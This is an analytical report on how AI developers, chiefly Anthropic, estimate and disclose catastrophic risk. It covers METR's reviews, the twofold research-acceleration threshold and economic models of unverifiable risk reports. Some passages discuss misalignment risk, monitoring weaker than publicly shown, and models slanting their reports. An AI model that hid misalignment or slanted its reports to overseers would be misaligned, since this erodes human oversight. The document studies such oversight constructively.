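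Outsiders can check some of the steps even if they can't check the total. Testers can count how often attackers get past a filter, and researchers can run laboratory trials to count how many novices complete a task. The number of people who would attempt an attack is much harder to estimate. If inspectors had fixed just two of the five figures in the earlier example, a developer that cut each of the other three by a quarter would still have ended up at 1.7 in 1,000, well over the limit.

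### The staff survey behind Anthropic's February report

In May 2026, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explained how Anthropic ran the 16-person survey behind its conclusion that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher.

On the most important question, the lowest possible answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have had to give the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%. Five of the 16 participants initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five, but not the participants whose answers were reassuring. It reported that the five had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never directly answered the question again. Anthropic nevertheless wrote that none of the participants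 believed the model met the threshold, and METR objected that this counted a missing answer as a negative one.

The survey's wording may also have influenced staff. They read in the title and opening that their answers would help rule ASL-4 in or out, and one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered the wording a minor problem and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five employees. It was more concerned about the crude answer options and about whether staff could judge the matter at all. Its own trials with software developers had left it sceptical that people accurately assess AI's effect on their work. METR also pointed out that AI could speed up research dramatically while people still chose the direction of the research, so ruling out full automation did not rule out the danger.

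METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. But it relied on evidence from outside Anthropic's report, including its own tests of the model and months of public use without credible signs that the model was automating a dangerous field. METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer such as "<1% chance".

Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but its argument would have looked much the same if the model had been considerably more capable. This problem applies to if-then commitments as well as risk scores, because the survey was meant to decide whether the model had crossed a fixed capability threshold. The threshold gave a yes-or-no answer, but that answer depended on 16 people's guesses about the next three months.

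### Grading a risk in words

In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) made a more structured argument about the risk that its models might pursue harmful aims of their own. It breaks this risk into eight main claims, mostly graded in words. For example, it is "very unlikely" that a model has severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. If one did, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, this assessment is the most formal of the report's three risk assessments.

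Readers can turn these words into very different numbers. Someone who takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% and "somewhat likely" to mean 80% will put the chance that such misalignment exists and the safeguards fail to contain it at 2 in 1,000. Someone who takes them to mean 10% and 55% will get 45 in 1,000. Other claims, such as the claim that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, would reduce both figures.

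METR's reviewers accepted Anthropic's overall rating of "low" but not all of the reasoning. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. This matters for the next model because capabilities are the most likely of these to change. The reviewers described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

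They had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the published report could therefore have followed every step of the argument and still been too optimistic about the monitoring it relied on.

For their review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to redact the review or stop its publication. It redacted nothing, and they say that none of their conclusions changed during that process. METR had far more internal data for its next review, in November. That review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold.

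### Whether a trigger avoids the same judgement

Supporters of scores reply that triggers involve just as much judgement but make it less visible. Collman and colleagues argue that a decision to go ahead already implies an acceptable level of risk, and SaferAI argues in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* that choosing a capability threshold and its safeguards does too. SaferAI's post describes a hypothetical argument between two people about whether ASL-3 safeguards are enough. One fears an attack that kills more than a million people. The other puts the chance of that at about 5%, and considers this acceptable. They disagree about how much risk society should tolerate, which further tests of the model would not settle.

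The staff survey supports this reply. If Anthropic had asked the 16 employees it surveyed for percentages and published them, outsiders could have seen whether "unlikely" meant 2% or 40%. In SaferAI's cyber study, Murray and colleagues published both the human estimates and Claude's, so readers can see that the two differ more than tenfold, and that the gap comes much more from the numbers of attackers and sums of money than from the chances of success. SaferAI also points to nuclear power, where early risk estimates were poor, but publishing the methods invited outside criticism, and engineers and regulators improved them over time.

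The German evidence is less encouraging. Supervisors there could inspect the banks' models and compare their estimates with actual defaults, yet the banks understated risk in every year of the study. Finding a bad estimate does little good unless someone has the power to change it and is willing to do so. Regulators have since limited how far banks' own models can lower their capital requirements.

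An independent estimate of the same risk may help more than access to the developer's workings. Behn and colleagues found less understatement of risk for firms with a credit rating from an outside agency, perhaps because a supervisor could easily compare the two estimates. Only 0.1% of the firms had such a rating, so this evidence is weak. In AI, a regulator or an organisation such as METR could estimate a model's risk separately, preferably before seeing the developer's estimate.

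A trigger has the advantage of needing fewer contestable judgements. A developer that wants to avoid setting off a trigger may have to defend a single doubtful claim, such as that its model's help is not "significant", and critics can concentrate on that claim. With a score, the developer can spread the same wishful thinking over dozens of inputs, and reviewers have to check them all. Even a short argument takes time to check. The main evidence in the February report's section on automated research was a 16-person survey. METR began its formal review of that section on March 6, 2026, and sent Anthropic its finished versions on April 27, more than seven weeks later. By then Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, to which the section did not apply.

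## Anthropic's twofold-acceleration threshold in 2026

Most of Anthropic's capability thresholds depend on words such as "significantly", but its threshold for automated AI research includes a number. Anthropic considers it met if AI progress is running at twice its earlier rate, plausibly because AI systems are doing much of the research. This is a fixed cutoff on a continuous quantity that people can only estimate. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that it was below the threshold. On November 10, it told investors that it had met the threshold.

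Anthropic singles out AI research because faster progress there could make every other danger arrive sooner. If a model that can design new weapons is two years away at the old rate of progress, doubling that rate leaves a developer only one year to prepare.

### What has to double

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the threshold can be met in two ways. The first is for Anthropic to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second, which was at issue in 2026, is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. For this, Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities progressing at twice the baseline rate. It must also be plausible that the doubling comes substantially from automated research or engineering, rather than extra staff or computing power. Finally, even greater acceleration must seem likely if the trend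 continues.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress at the baseline rate in one year. If a developer normally triples its training compute each year and finds algorithms that get three times as much out of each operation, its yearly progress is equivalent to a 3 × 3 = 9-fold increase in compute. Two normal years are equivalent to a 9 × 9 = 81-fold increase, so the developer has doubled its rate if it achieves the equivalent of an 81-fold increase in one year.

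Researchers have to become far more than twice as productive to achieve this. If training compute still only triples, better algorithms must supply the remaining 27-fold gain. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, that is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experimental compute matter equally,

speed of algorithmic progress = √(labour × experimental compute),

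so tripling the speed with the same compute takes nine times as much labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used this reasoning to estimate that AI would have to multiply researchers' labour by four to nine to double overall progress. The figure might now be about ten, because researchers have already used up some of the easier ideas. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its work at Anthropic.

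Anthropic's pace of progress has to be double two baselines. The first is the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, which is hard to establish because nobody can observe it. The second is the fastest extended rate it has seen without such help, over at least three generations of models.

This makes the baseline depend on what caused earlier gains. If Anthropic sped up in late 2025 because it hired more people, and kept up that pace for three generations, the faster pace could become the baseline, and Anthropic would have to double it to reach the threshold. If AI caused the speed-up, the slower pace would remain the baseline. A developer that credits its progress to hiring could therefore weaken the case that AI is responsible and also raise the threshold.

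### How Anthropic reworded the threshold

Version 2.2 of the policy, in force until February 2026, had two thresholds for AI research. The lower was the ability to replace an entry-level researcher, which Anthropic's 16-person staff survey was meant to assess. The higher was "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", where effective scaling counts better algorithms as if they were extra compute. Anthropic defined this as the world's most capable model advancing as much in one year as it would in two at the average rate from 2018 to 2024. It estimated that rate at roughly 35-fold a year, so the threshold was an actual or projected gain of about a thousandfold in one year.

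By version 3.4, Anthropic had removed the entry-level threshold, replaced the 2018–2024 average with its own fastest pace without much AI help, and spelled out how AI and other causes should count. Its August Risk Report lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the policy changes since February, so at least part of this rewording came after version 3.0.

The new baseline is more relevant but harder to check. Much higher spending on computing could by itself have pushed progress past twice the 2018–2024 average, triggering the old threshold for a reason that had little to do with automated research. But outsiders can study the history of the world's leading models without Anthropic's help, while only Anthropic has full records of its own models.

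Anthropic says in version 3.4 that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards. The entry-level threshold had filled roughly that role, though the survey showed it was not easy to measure either.

### "Less than a factor of 2"

In its August Risk Report, published on August 14, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic was noticeably less confident in this rating than before, because models had become too good for its best task-based tests to measure further improvement. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its products. In the public version of the report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research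 significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

METR read a private version of the report, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration in that version was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private report's figures for one leading indicator, a measure that should change before benchmark scores do.

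The public statement was true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but the 1.5% gap is far smaller than any plausible error in the estimate. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Someone with that view could have read "less than a factor of 2" in August and seen no reason to reconsider, but "roughly two" would have surprised them.

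METR concluded that the models Anthropic had on July 15, the date the report covered, posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly crossed what it called an early-warning threshold. It did not say they probably had. Zinner notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it by then.

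The two parts of METR's conclusion are consistent because the threshold measures how fast AI is improving, while the immediate danger depends on what current models can do and how well the company contains them. Anthropic's crossing the threshold therefore doesn't mean the immediate danger is high, but the "low" rating might change quickly.

### METR's own estimate

METR also made its own estimate of the acceleration. Between August 12 and October 29, it had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time evaluators at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evaluators held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. METR did not ask to try the unreleased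 models itself, and Anthropic did not offer them.

The part of the estimate that METR could publish relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR plotted each model's score against time. For internal models it could use the date when most employees gained access, so it could include models that Anthropic never released. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

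Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's unreleased models make it untenable to argue that the company's progress jumped once, with the first Mythos model, and then continued at the old rate. The public models alone left room for that argument. Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks earlier, and about 1.7 in a later card for a Haiku model. Adding the newer internal models raised the figure to 1.9.

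The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only uncertainty about each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty varies across tasks, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said this might be because it had understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

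METR also measured its baseline over the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's policy requires the fastest extended stretch. The recent trend on METR's graph is about 29 points a year, or 1.9 times the earlier pace, which implies that the earlier pace was about 15 points a year. If Anthropic's fastest three generations without much AI help had instead gained 18 points a year, the acceleration would be only 1.6 times. METR warned that Anthropic may have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger.

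After weighing all its evidence, including what it could not publish, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. It is unclear how far the gains extend to open-ended work, because benchmarks need tasks with answers that someone can grade.

METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration is not enough to settle whether Anthropic had crossed the twofold threshold. If the estimate's confidence interval is a rough guide to the probabilities, and 1.9 is as likely to be too low as too high, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. The choice of model and baseline adds uncertainty that this calculation leaves out. A developer that must answer yes or no can defend either answer, but publishing the estimate as "1.9, probably between 1.5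 and 2.8" would let readers judge that answer.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

Even a clear doubling would not meet the threshold if Anthropic achieved it entirely by buying more computers and hiring more people. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and the company's staff did not agree on AI's share.

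In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. This is close to Cotra's estimate of what a twofold acceleration would require. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, since people who finish coding an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for the computers to run it, and the result may not help.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's 80% is too high because it leaves out the computing power that researchers use for experiments, as opposed to training finished models. Tadepalli uses a model in which

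software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45.

If AI multiplies labour and Anthropic expands its experimental compute by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. That would reduce METR's 80% to about 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

Anthropic may have bought the extra compute only because AI gave its researchers more ideas to test. The compute would then be partly an effect of automation, even though the policy lists it as a separate factor, and the policy's wording doesn't determine how to count it.

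Anthropic needs only to find it plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automation. Requiring AI alone to double the pace would have been stricter and even harder to test. If AI is responsible for 80% of an increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7, which is not a doubling. Under the actual policy, a share of 80% surely qualifies, and 44% probably does too. The argument over AI's share is therefore unlikely to change whether Anthropic has met its own threshold, though it matters a good deal to anyone deciding what to regulate.

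### The stock-market filings

While METR was finishing its work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. In the first version of its prospectus, filed on October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

METR published its findings three days later. Cotra read them the next day, without access to the unpublished evidence, and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

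In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The model did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's whole research staff. The following day, Anthropic amended its prospectus again and said it had determined that the threshold was met. It based this determination on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on anything it had observed from current models. It also removed a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

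The system card and the filing can both be right. A developer could expect to make two normal years of progress in the coming year, thanks to models it is still training, even if its latest released model can't automate much research. Because the policy covers both what Anthropic observes and what it expects, a finding about one model doesn't settle the company's position.

It makes sense to count expectations because much of Anthropic's evidence, as it said in the filing, "is derived from lagging indicators". By the time benchmark scores show a faster trend, the research behind it has already happened, so a developer that waits for proof will start its safeguards late. But expectations are much harder to check than past results. As Zinner points out, Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

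### What followed from crossing the line

The threshold is one of the most serious in Anthropic's policy, but meeting it required Anthropic to do very little immediately. The company plans ambitious research into protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers. It also plans to log all critical AI development and have AI systems search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. Its plans also include systematic tests of Claude's alignment, Risk Reports with at least one outside review, and a goal for finding jailbreaks, which Anthropic had already marked as completed in October.

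Anthropic's recommendations for the industry at this threshold are far stricter. A developer should make a strong argument that even users backed by leading states would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the model or stealing it. The same argument should cover malicious employees with the highest levels of access, up to the chief executive. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own.

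Several of the policy's firmer duties depend on a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines as one it concludes has crossed this threshold. One is to get a full outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report. But the November 10 determination was about future models and the overall rate of progress, and Anthropic did not name a current model as having crossed the threshold. On a literal reading, the company met the threshold without having any model that required this review.

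The promise to delay while Anthropic has a clear lead is slightly broader, because it also covers a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop". But it doesn't apply in a close race, so Anthropic could then expect to double its rate of progress, say so publicly and continue development.

Meeting the threshold did not set a reporting deadline. Anthropic's next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027 on the usual schedule. The company must report within 30 days if it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from automated research or misalignment than those it has already analysed in public. A forecast of faster progress is not by itself such a determination.

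On November 10, Anthropic said that it was still evaluating the implications and that further reports would follow. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. By early December, Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models and adopted a waiting period before using new ones in its own research. These steps may have been a response to the same concerns, but they can't be attributed to the written trigger, because the policy's plan for this threshold required neither.

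Under version 2.2, by contrast, crossing the higher research threshold would have called for security against state-backed thieves, which Karnofsky thought could mean pausing for years. That difference may explain why Anthropic could announce the crossing at all. It supports Karnofsky's expectation that a company will be franker about danger when the finding is less burdensome, but it also makes the announcement weak evidence that a developer would admit to crossing a line with severe consequences for itself.

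### What outsiders could and could not contest

The number in the policy gave critics something specific to argue about. METR could compare 1.97 with 2 and say that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold, Cotra could go further, and Tadepalli could question how much of the acceleration was due to AI. If Anthropic had promised only to describe its overall rate of progress, it could have called the change "significant" in both August and November, and nobody could have shown that its position had changed. The threshold also gave the company a specific statement to make in its prospectus. US securities law makes companies liable for material misstatements to investors, and that liability may have prompted the statement as much as the policy did.

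However, Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's reviews. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could describe the kinds of evidence missing, which included intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic improvement, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

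Outsiders could still test the part that METR published. A LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude redraw METR's graph and found that a jump with the first Mythos model, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate, also matched the data quite well. This would matter for the threshold because a one-off jump could almost double progress for a single year. With an old rate of 15 points a year, a jump of 5 points and a new rate of 24.5 would add up to 29.5 points in the first year but only 24.5 in the next. METR may have had good evidence against this explanation, but readers can't see it.

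The missing forecasts are a bigger obstacle, because Anthropic based its November determination on expectations. Outsiders who doubt that the company was still below the threshold in July can cite METR's calculation of 1.97, but they have no comparable figure if they doubt the November determination or think Anthropic should have made it sooner. Forecasts also help show whether the acceleration will continue, which is one of the policy's conditions. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic removed its analysis of particular bottlenecks.

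Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to speed up. This concern is reasonable and will arise with almost any threshold for automated research, since strong evidence that a developer has found a way to double its rate of progress may also help rivals do the same. But it doesn't justify hiding the evidence from a regulator that can keep secrets. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks legislators should want to see METR's full report.

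METR's access also depended on Anthropic's continued cooperation. Partway through, the company withdrew a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. None of this shows that METR softened its findings, and its published conclusion was less reassuring than Anthropic's. But no outsider could repeat the assessment without Anthropic's permission.

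The threshold's wording also let Anthropic choose when to declare it met. It takes effect when the company "determines" that progress has doubled or will double, and it sets no minimum probability for the word "expect". A developer could declare the threshold met at a 30% chance of doubling or wait until 90%. In August Anthropic already thought it plausible that it had exceeded a factor of 2. Under a rule like version 2.2's, which made Anthropic act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show otherwise, that admission would probably have been enough to trigger the threshold.

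Instead, 88 days passed between the public statement in August and the determination in November. If Anthropic was by then progressing at twice its old rate, it made as much progress in those 88 days as it would previously have made in nearly six months.

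## A simple model of fixed rules, reported scores and limited discretion

Anthropic decided when its research had accelerated enough to meet its own threshold. It had the best evidence, but it would also have borne the burden of any strict safeguards that followed. Economists have studied this combination of better information and a conflicting interest since the late 1970s, usually with the example of a manager who knows more than head office about an investment and wants to spend more on it. Their models show when a fixed rule, a reported score or the informed party's own choice works best. Applying these models to AI is only illustrative, because nobody can measure the quantities involved.

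Suppose every AI model has a risk r between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and only its developer knows r. A regulator acting for society wants the level of safeguards, s, to equal r. The developer pays for the safeguards and wants s = r − b, where b is the gap between the two sides' interests. Everyone knows b. Society's loss is (s − r)², so safeguards that are 0.2 too weak are four times as bad as those that are 0.1 too weak, and being too strong is as bad as being too weak by the same amount. The developer's loss is the squared distance from its own target. The least risky model needs safeguards of zero on this scale, so a developer left alone could choose less than zero.

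If the regulator ignores what the developer knows, its best rule is s = 0.5 for every model. Society's expected loss is then the average of (0.5 − r)², which is 1/12, or about 0.083. This loss doesn't depend on b, because the developer has no influence over s.

### What an unverifiable report can convey

The regulator could instead ask for a risk score that it can't check. Let b = 0.1 and suppose the regulator believes every report. A developer with a risk of 0.8 wants safeguards of 0.7, so it reports 0.7. If the regulator realises this and adds 0.1 to every report, the developer reports 0.6. Each further correction lowers the report again, so exact reporting can't be sustained.

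Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that the informed party can still convey some information, but only coarsely, in effect by revealing which of several intervals the truth lies in. With b = 0.1, there are at most two intervals, divided at 0.7. A regulator that hears "low" requires 0.35, the average risk between 0 and 0.7, and one that hears "high" requires 0.85. A developer with a risk of exactly 0.7 wants a requirement of 0.6, halfway between the two, so it doesn't mind which word it uses. A developer with a risk of 0.8 wants 0.7, which is closer to 0.85 than to 0.35, so it reports "high".

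Each interval is 4b longer than the next one up the risk scale, and N intervals fit only if

2bN(N − 1) < 1.

The average squared error within an interval of length L is L²/12, and the risk falls in that interval with probability L. The expected loss for b = 0.1 is therefore (0.7³ + 0.3³)/12, or about 0.031. With b = 0.3, even two intervals don't fit, because 2 × 0.3 × 2 = 1.2, which is more than 1. The report carries no information, so the regulator goes back to requiring 0.5 for every model, with an expected loss of 0.083. Reports become useless once b reaches 1/4.

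Even with a gap as small as b = 0.01, a developer can convey only seven levels of risk. If it published its score to three decimal places, a regulator that understood the developer's interests would still learn only which of the seven ranges the risk was in. A granular score from an interested party may therefore contain no more information than a rating from a short list of named levels.

The theory may be too pessimistic about honesty. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) note in *Truthful AI Advisors* that people in laboratory experiments often reveal more than the theory predicts. They gave the same game to eight language models, which revealed 1.8 to 4.5 times as much information as the theory allows. The models typically stated the truth plus their own bias, so a listener who knows the bias can subtract it. But a company that deals with the same regulator for years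 has more opportunity to learn what the regulator subtracts, and more money at stake.

### Letting the developer choose

The regulator's difficulty comes partly from being free to respond to a report however it likes. It could instead promise a response in advance. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) cites the economist Bengt Holmström's point that delegating a decision is equivalent to asking for information and promising to act on it in a particular way. If a regulator promises to require safeguards equal to the reported risk, the developer reports r − b and gets exactly the level of safeguards it wants. The formula that turned German banks' default estimates into capital requirements was such a promise.

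Under full discretion the developer uses everything it knows but makes every model's safeguards too weak by b, so the loss is b². With b = 0.1 this is 0.010, about an eighth of the loss from the fixed rule and a third of the loss from unverifiable reports.

Full discretion beats reporting whenever reports convey anything at all. With N levels, the loss from reporting is

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

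If N is at least 2, the second term alone is at least b². According to Alonso and Matouschek, Wouter Dessein reached a similar conclusion for many other distributions of risk. A regulator that can't check a developer's score and won't commit to a response may therefore do better to let the developer decide, if their interests are fairly close.

When b exceeds about 0.289, b² is more than 1/12, so the fixed rule is better than full discretion. At b = 0.3, the loss is 0.090 under full discretion and 0.083 under the fixed rule. This ranking depends on developers being able to choose safeguards below zero. If zero were the minimum, the loss under full discretion would be only 0.072, and full discretion would still be better.

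### Adding a binding minimum

The regulator can also let the developer choose any safeguards above a binding minimum. Suppose the minimum is b. Developers with risks below 2b want less than that, so they install the minimum, while the rest choose r − b. The expected loss is

∫₀²ᵇ (b − r)² dr + (1 − 2b)b² = b² − 4b³/3,

for b up to 1/2. With b = 0.1 this is 0.0087, and with b = 0.3 it is 0.054.

| Arrangement | Loss if b = 0.1 | Loss if b = 0.3 |
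|---|---|---|
| One fixed safeguard | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Unverifiable reports | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Full discretion | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Discretion above a minimum of b | 0.0087 | 0.054 |

The best minimum is b. If the minimum is m, the developers that install it have risks from 0 to m + b, which average (m + b)/2. The regulator would want these developers' safeguards to equal their average risk, and m equals (m + b)/2 only if m = b.

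Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, derived the equivalent rule for an agent that wants more than its principal does, where the minimum becomes a maximum. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, proved that no other binding rule does better in this setting, even one that chooses safeguards partly at random. As b grows, the best minimum rises and the developer has less discretion. At b = 1/2 the minimum is 0.5, and the rule is equivalent to the fixed safeguard because no developer wants to exceed the minimum by a meaningful amount.

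With b = 0.1, the minimum changes the safeguards only for models with risks below 0.2. A model with a risk of 0.9 still gets safeguards of 0.8, as it would under full discretion. A single minimum for every model can therefore improve the average without changing safeguards for the most dangerous models, which are the main concern in AI policy.

This analysis assumes that all risks are equally likely. Dangerous models are probably rarer than safe ones, but in that case Alonso and Matouschek's condition for a minimum to be the best rule still holds. If most models were instead clustered near the top of the risk scale, one fixed safeguard could be better than any discretion.

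The squared error is harder to defend because it treats shortfalls and excesses of the same size as equally bad, when safeguards that are too weak could allow a catastrophe and ones that are too strong mostly waste money. If a shortfall is w times as bad for society as an equal excess, the best minimum is b√w, provided this leaves developers some room above it. With b = 0.1, raising w from 1 to 4 raises the best minimum from 0.1 to 0.2.

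### If the gap is unknown

A regulator is unlikely to know b. The loss from a minimum of m is

b² − 2b³/3 − mb² + m³/3,

which is less than b² whenever m is less than 2b. A minimum therefore improves on full discretion unless the regulator sets it at more than twice the true gap. Suppose the regulator believes that b is 0.3 and sets the minimum there, but the true gap is 0.1. The loss is 0.015, compared with 0.010 under full discretion. The opposite mistake does less harm. If the minimum is 0.1 and the true gap is 0.3, the loss is 0.063, which is still well below the 0.090 from full discretion.

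If the regulator thinks the two gaps are equally likely, its best minimum is about 0.22, with an average loss of 0.033. Knowing the gap in each case would lower the average loss only to 0.031, so an approximate idea of a developer's interests is enough to set a useful minimum.

The regulator may also have no idea how common each level of risk is, and may care only about the worst case. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that no fixed set of permitted choices can then beat full discretion when b is 1/2 or less. The minimum of b, for example, has a worst-case loss of b², the same as full discretion. Choosing the permitted range at random slightly lowers the worst expected loss, from 0.090 to about 0.081 when b is 0.3.

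Uncertainty about b can also make some reports more believable. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) describes a model by John Morgan and Phillip Stocken in which the listener doesn't know whether the speaker is biased. An unbiased speaker can then be precise about news that a biased speaker would not want to give. For AI, this would mean that a developer's report of high risk deserves more trust than its report of low risk.

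### If someone can break the promise

If the developer can waive the minimum, the loss returns to b². With b = 0.3, a regulator that could enforce a single standard safeguard but not a minimum should choose the former, because its loss of 0.083 is less than the 0.090 under full discretion. Anthropic could remove the limit in its old pause commitment, so in this model the commitment would count as full discretion.

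The regulator must also keep its commitment to accept any permitted choice of safeguards. With b = 0.1, a developer that chooses safeguards of 0.7 reveals that its risk is 0.8, and the regulator is then tempted to demand safeguards of 0.8. This would reduce society's loss on that model by 0.010, but later developers would hide what they know. The regulator would again receive only two-level reports, and its expected loss on each later model would rise from 0.0087 to 0.031.

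Alonso and Matouschek studied this temptation in a game that repeats indefinitely. A decision-maker that cares enough about the future can keep its promise and leave the agent a continuous range of choices, while one that cares too little can offer only a few options. An AI regulator that changes its demands after every alarming report may therefore receive less informative reports.

A neutral intermediary can improve the outcome even if it has no power and no evidence of its own. Using Goltsman and colleagues' method with b = 0.3, the intermediary asks the developer whether its risk is above 0.867. If the developer says yes, the intermediary recommends safeguards of 0.7. If the developer says no, it usually recommends 0.433, but in about 13% of cases it recommends 0.7. Because of these false alarms, a recommendation of 0.7 doesn't prove that the risk is very high. The regulator therefore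 follows it instead of demanding 0.93, and a high-risk developer is willing to answer honestly.

The loss falls from 0.083 to 0.070, but a binding minimum would lower it to 0.054. An outside reviewer seems unlikely to raise false alarms about AI models deliberately. A reviewer with its own evidence could help much more.

### If outsiders can check the evidence

All these results assume that the developer can say anything about its risk, true or false. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this approach with one that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began in 1981, in which people can withhold information but can't lie. For example, a developer might have to hand over genuine test results or nothing.

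Suppose b = 0.1 and the regulator at first requires 0.5 from any developer that submits no evidence. Developers with risks below 0.5 submit theirs, because doing so lowers their requirement. Those with risks above 0.7 also submit, because 0.5 is further below the level they want than their true risk is above it. The silent developers have risks between 0.5 and 0.7, so the regulator raises their requirement to the average, 0.6. The silent developers are then those with risks between 0.6 and 0.8, and the regulator raises the requirement again. This continues until the requirement for silent developers reaches 1, every developer with a lower risk submits its evidence, and society's loss falls to zero.

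The argument fails if a developer could have an innocent reason for staying silent. It may not have run the test, or may be unable to work out the risk from the results, as Anthropic found with Opus 4. It may also have good news that it wants to hide from competitors, so readers can't assume that the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's review was bad.

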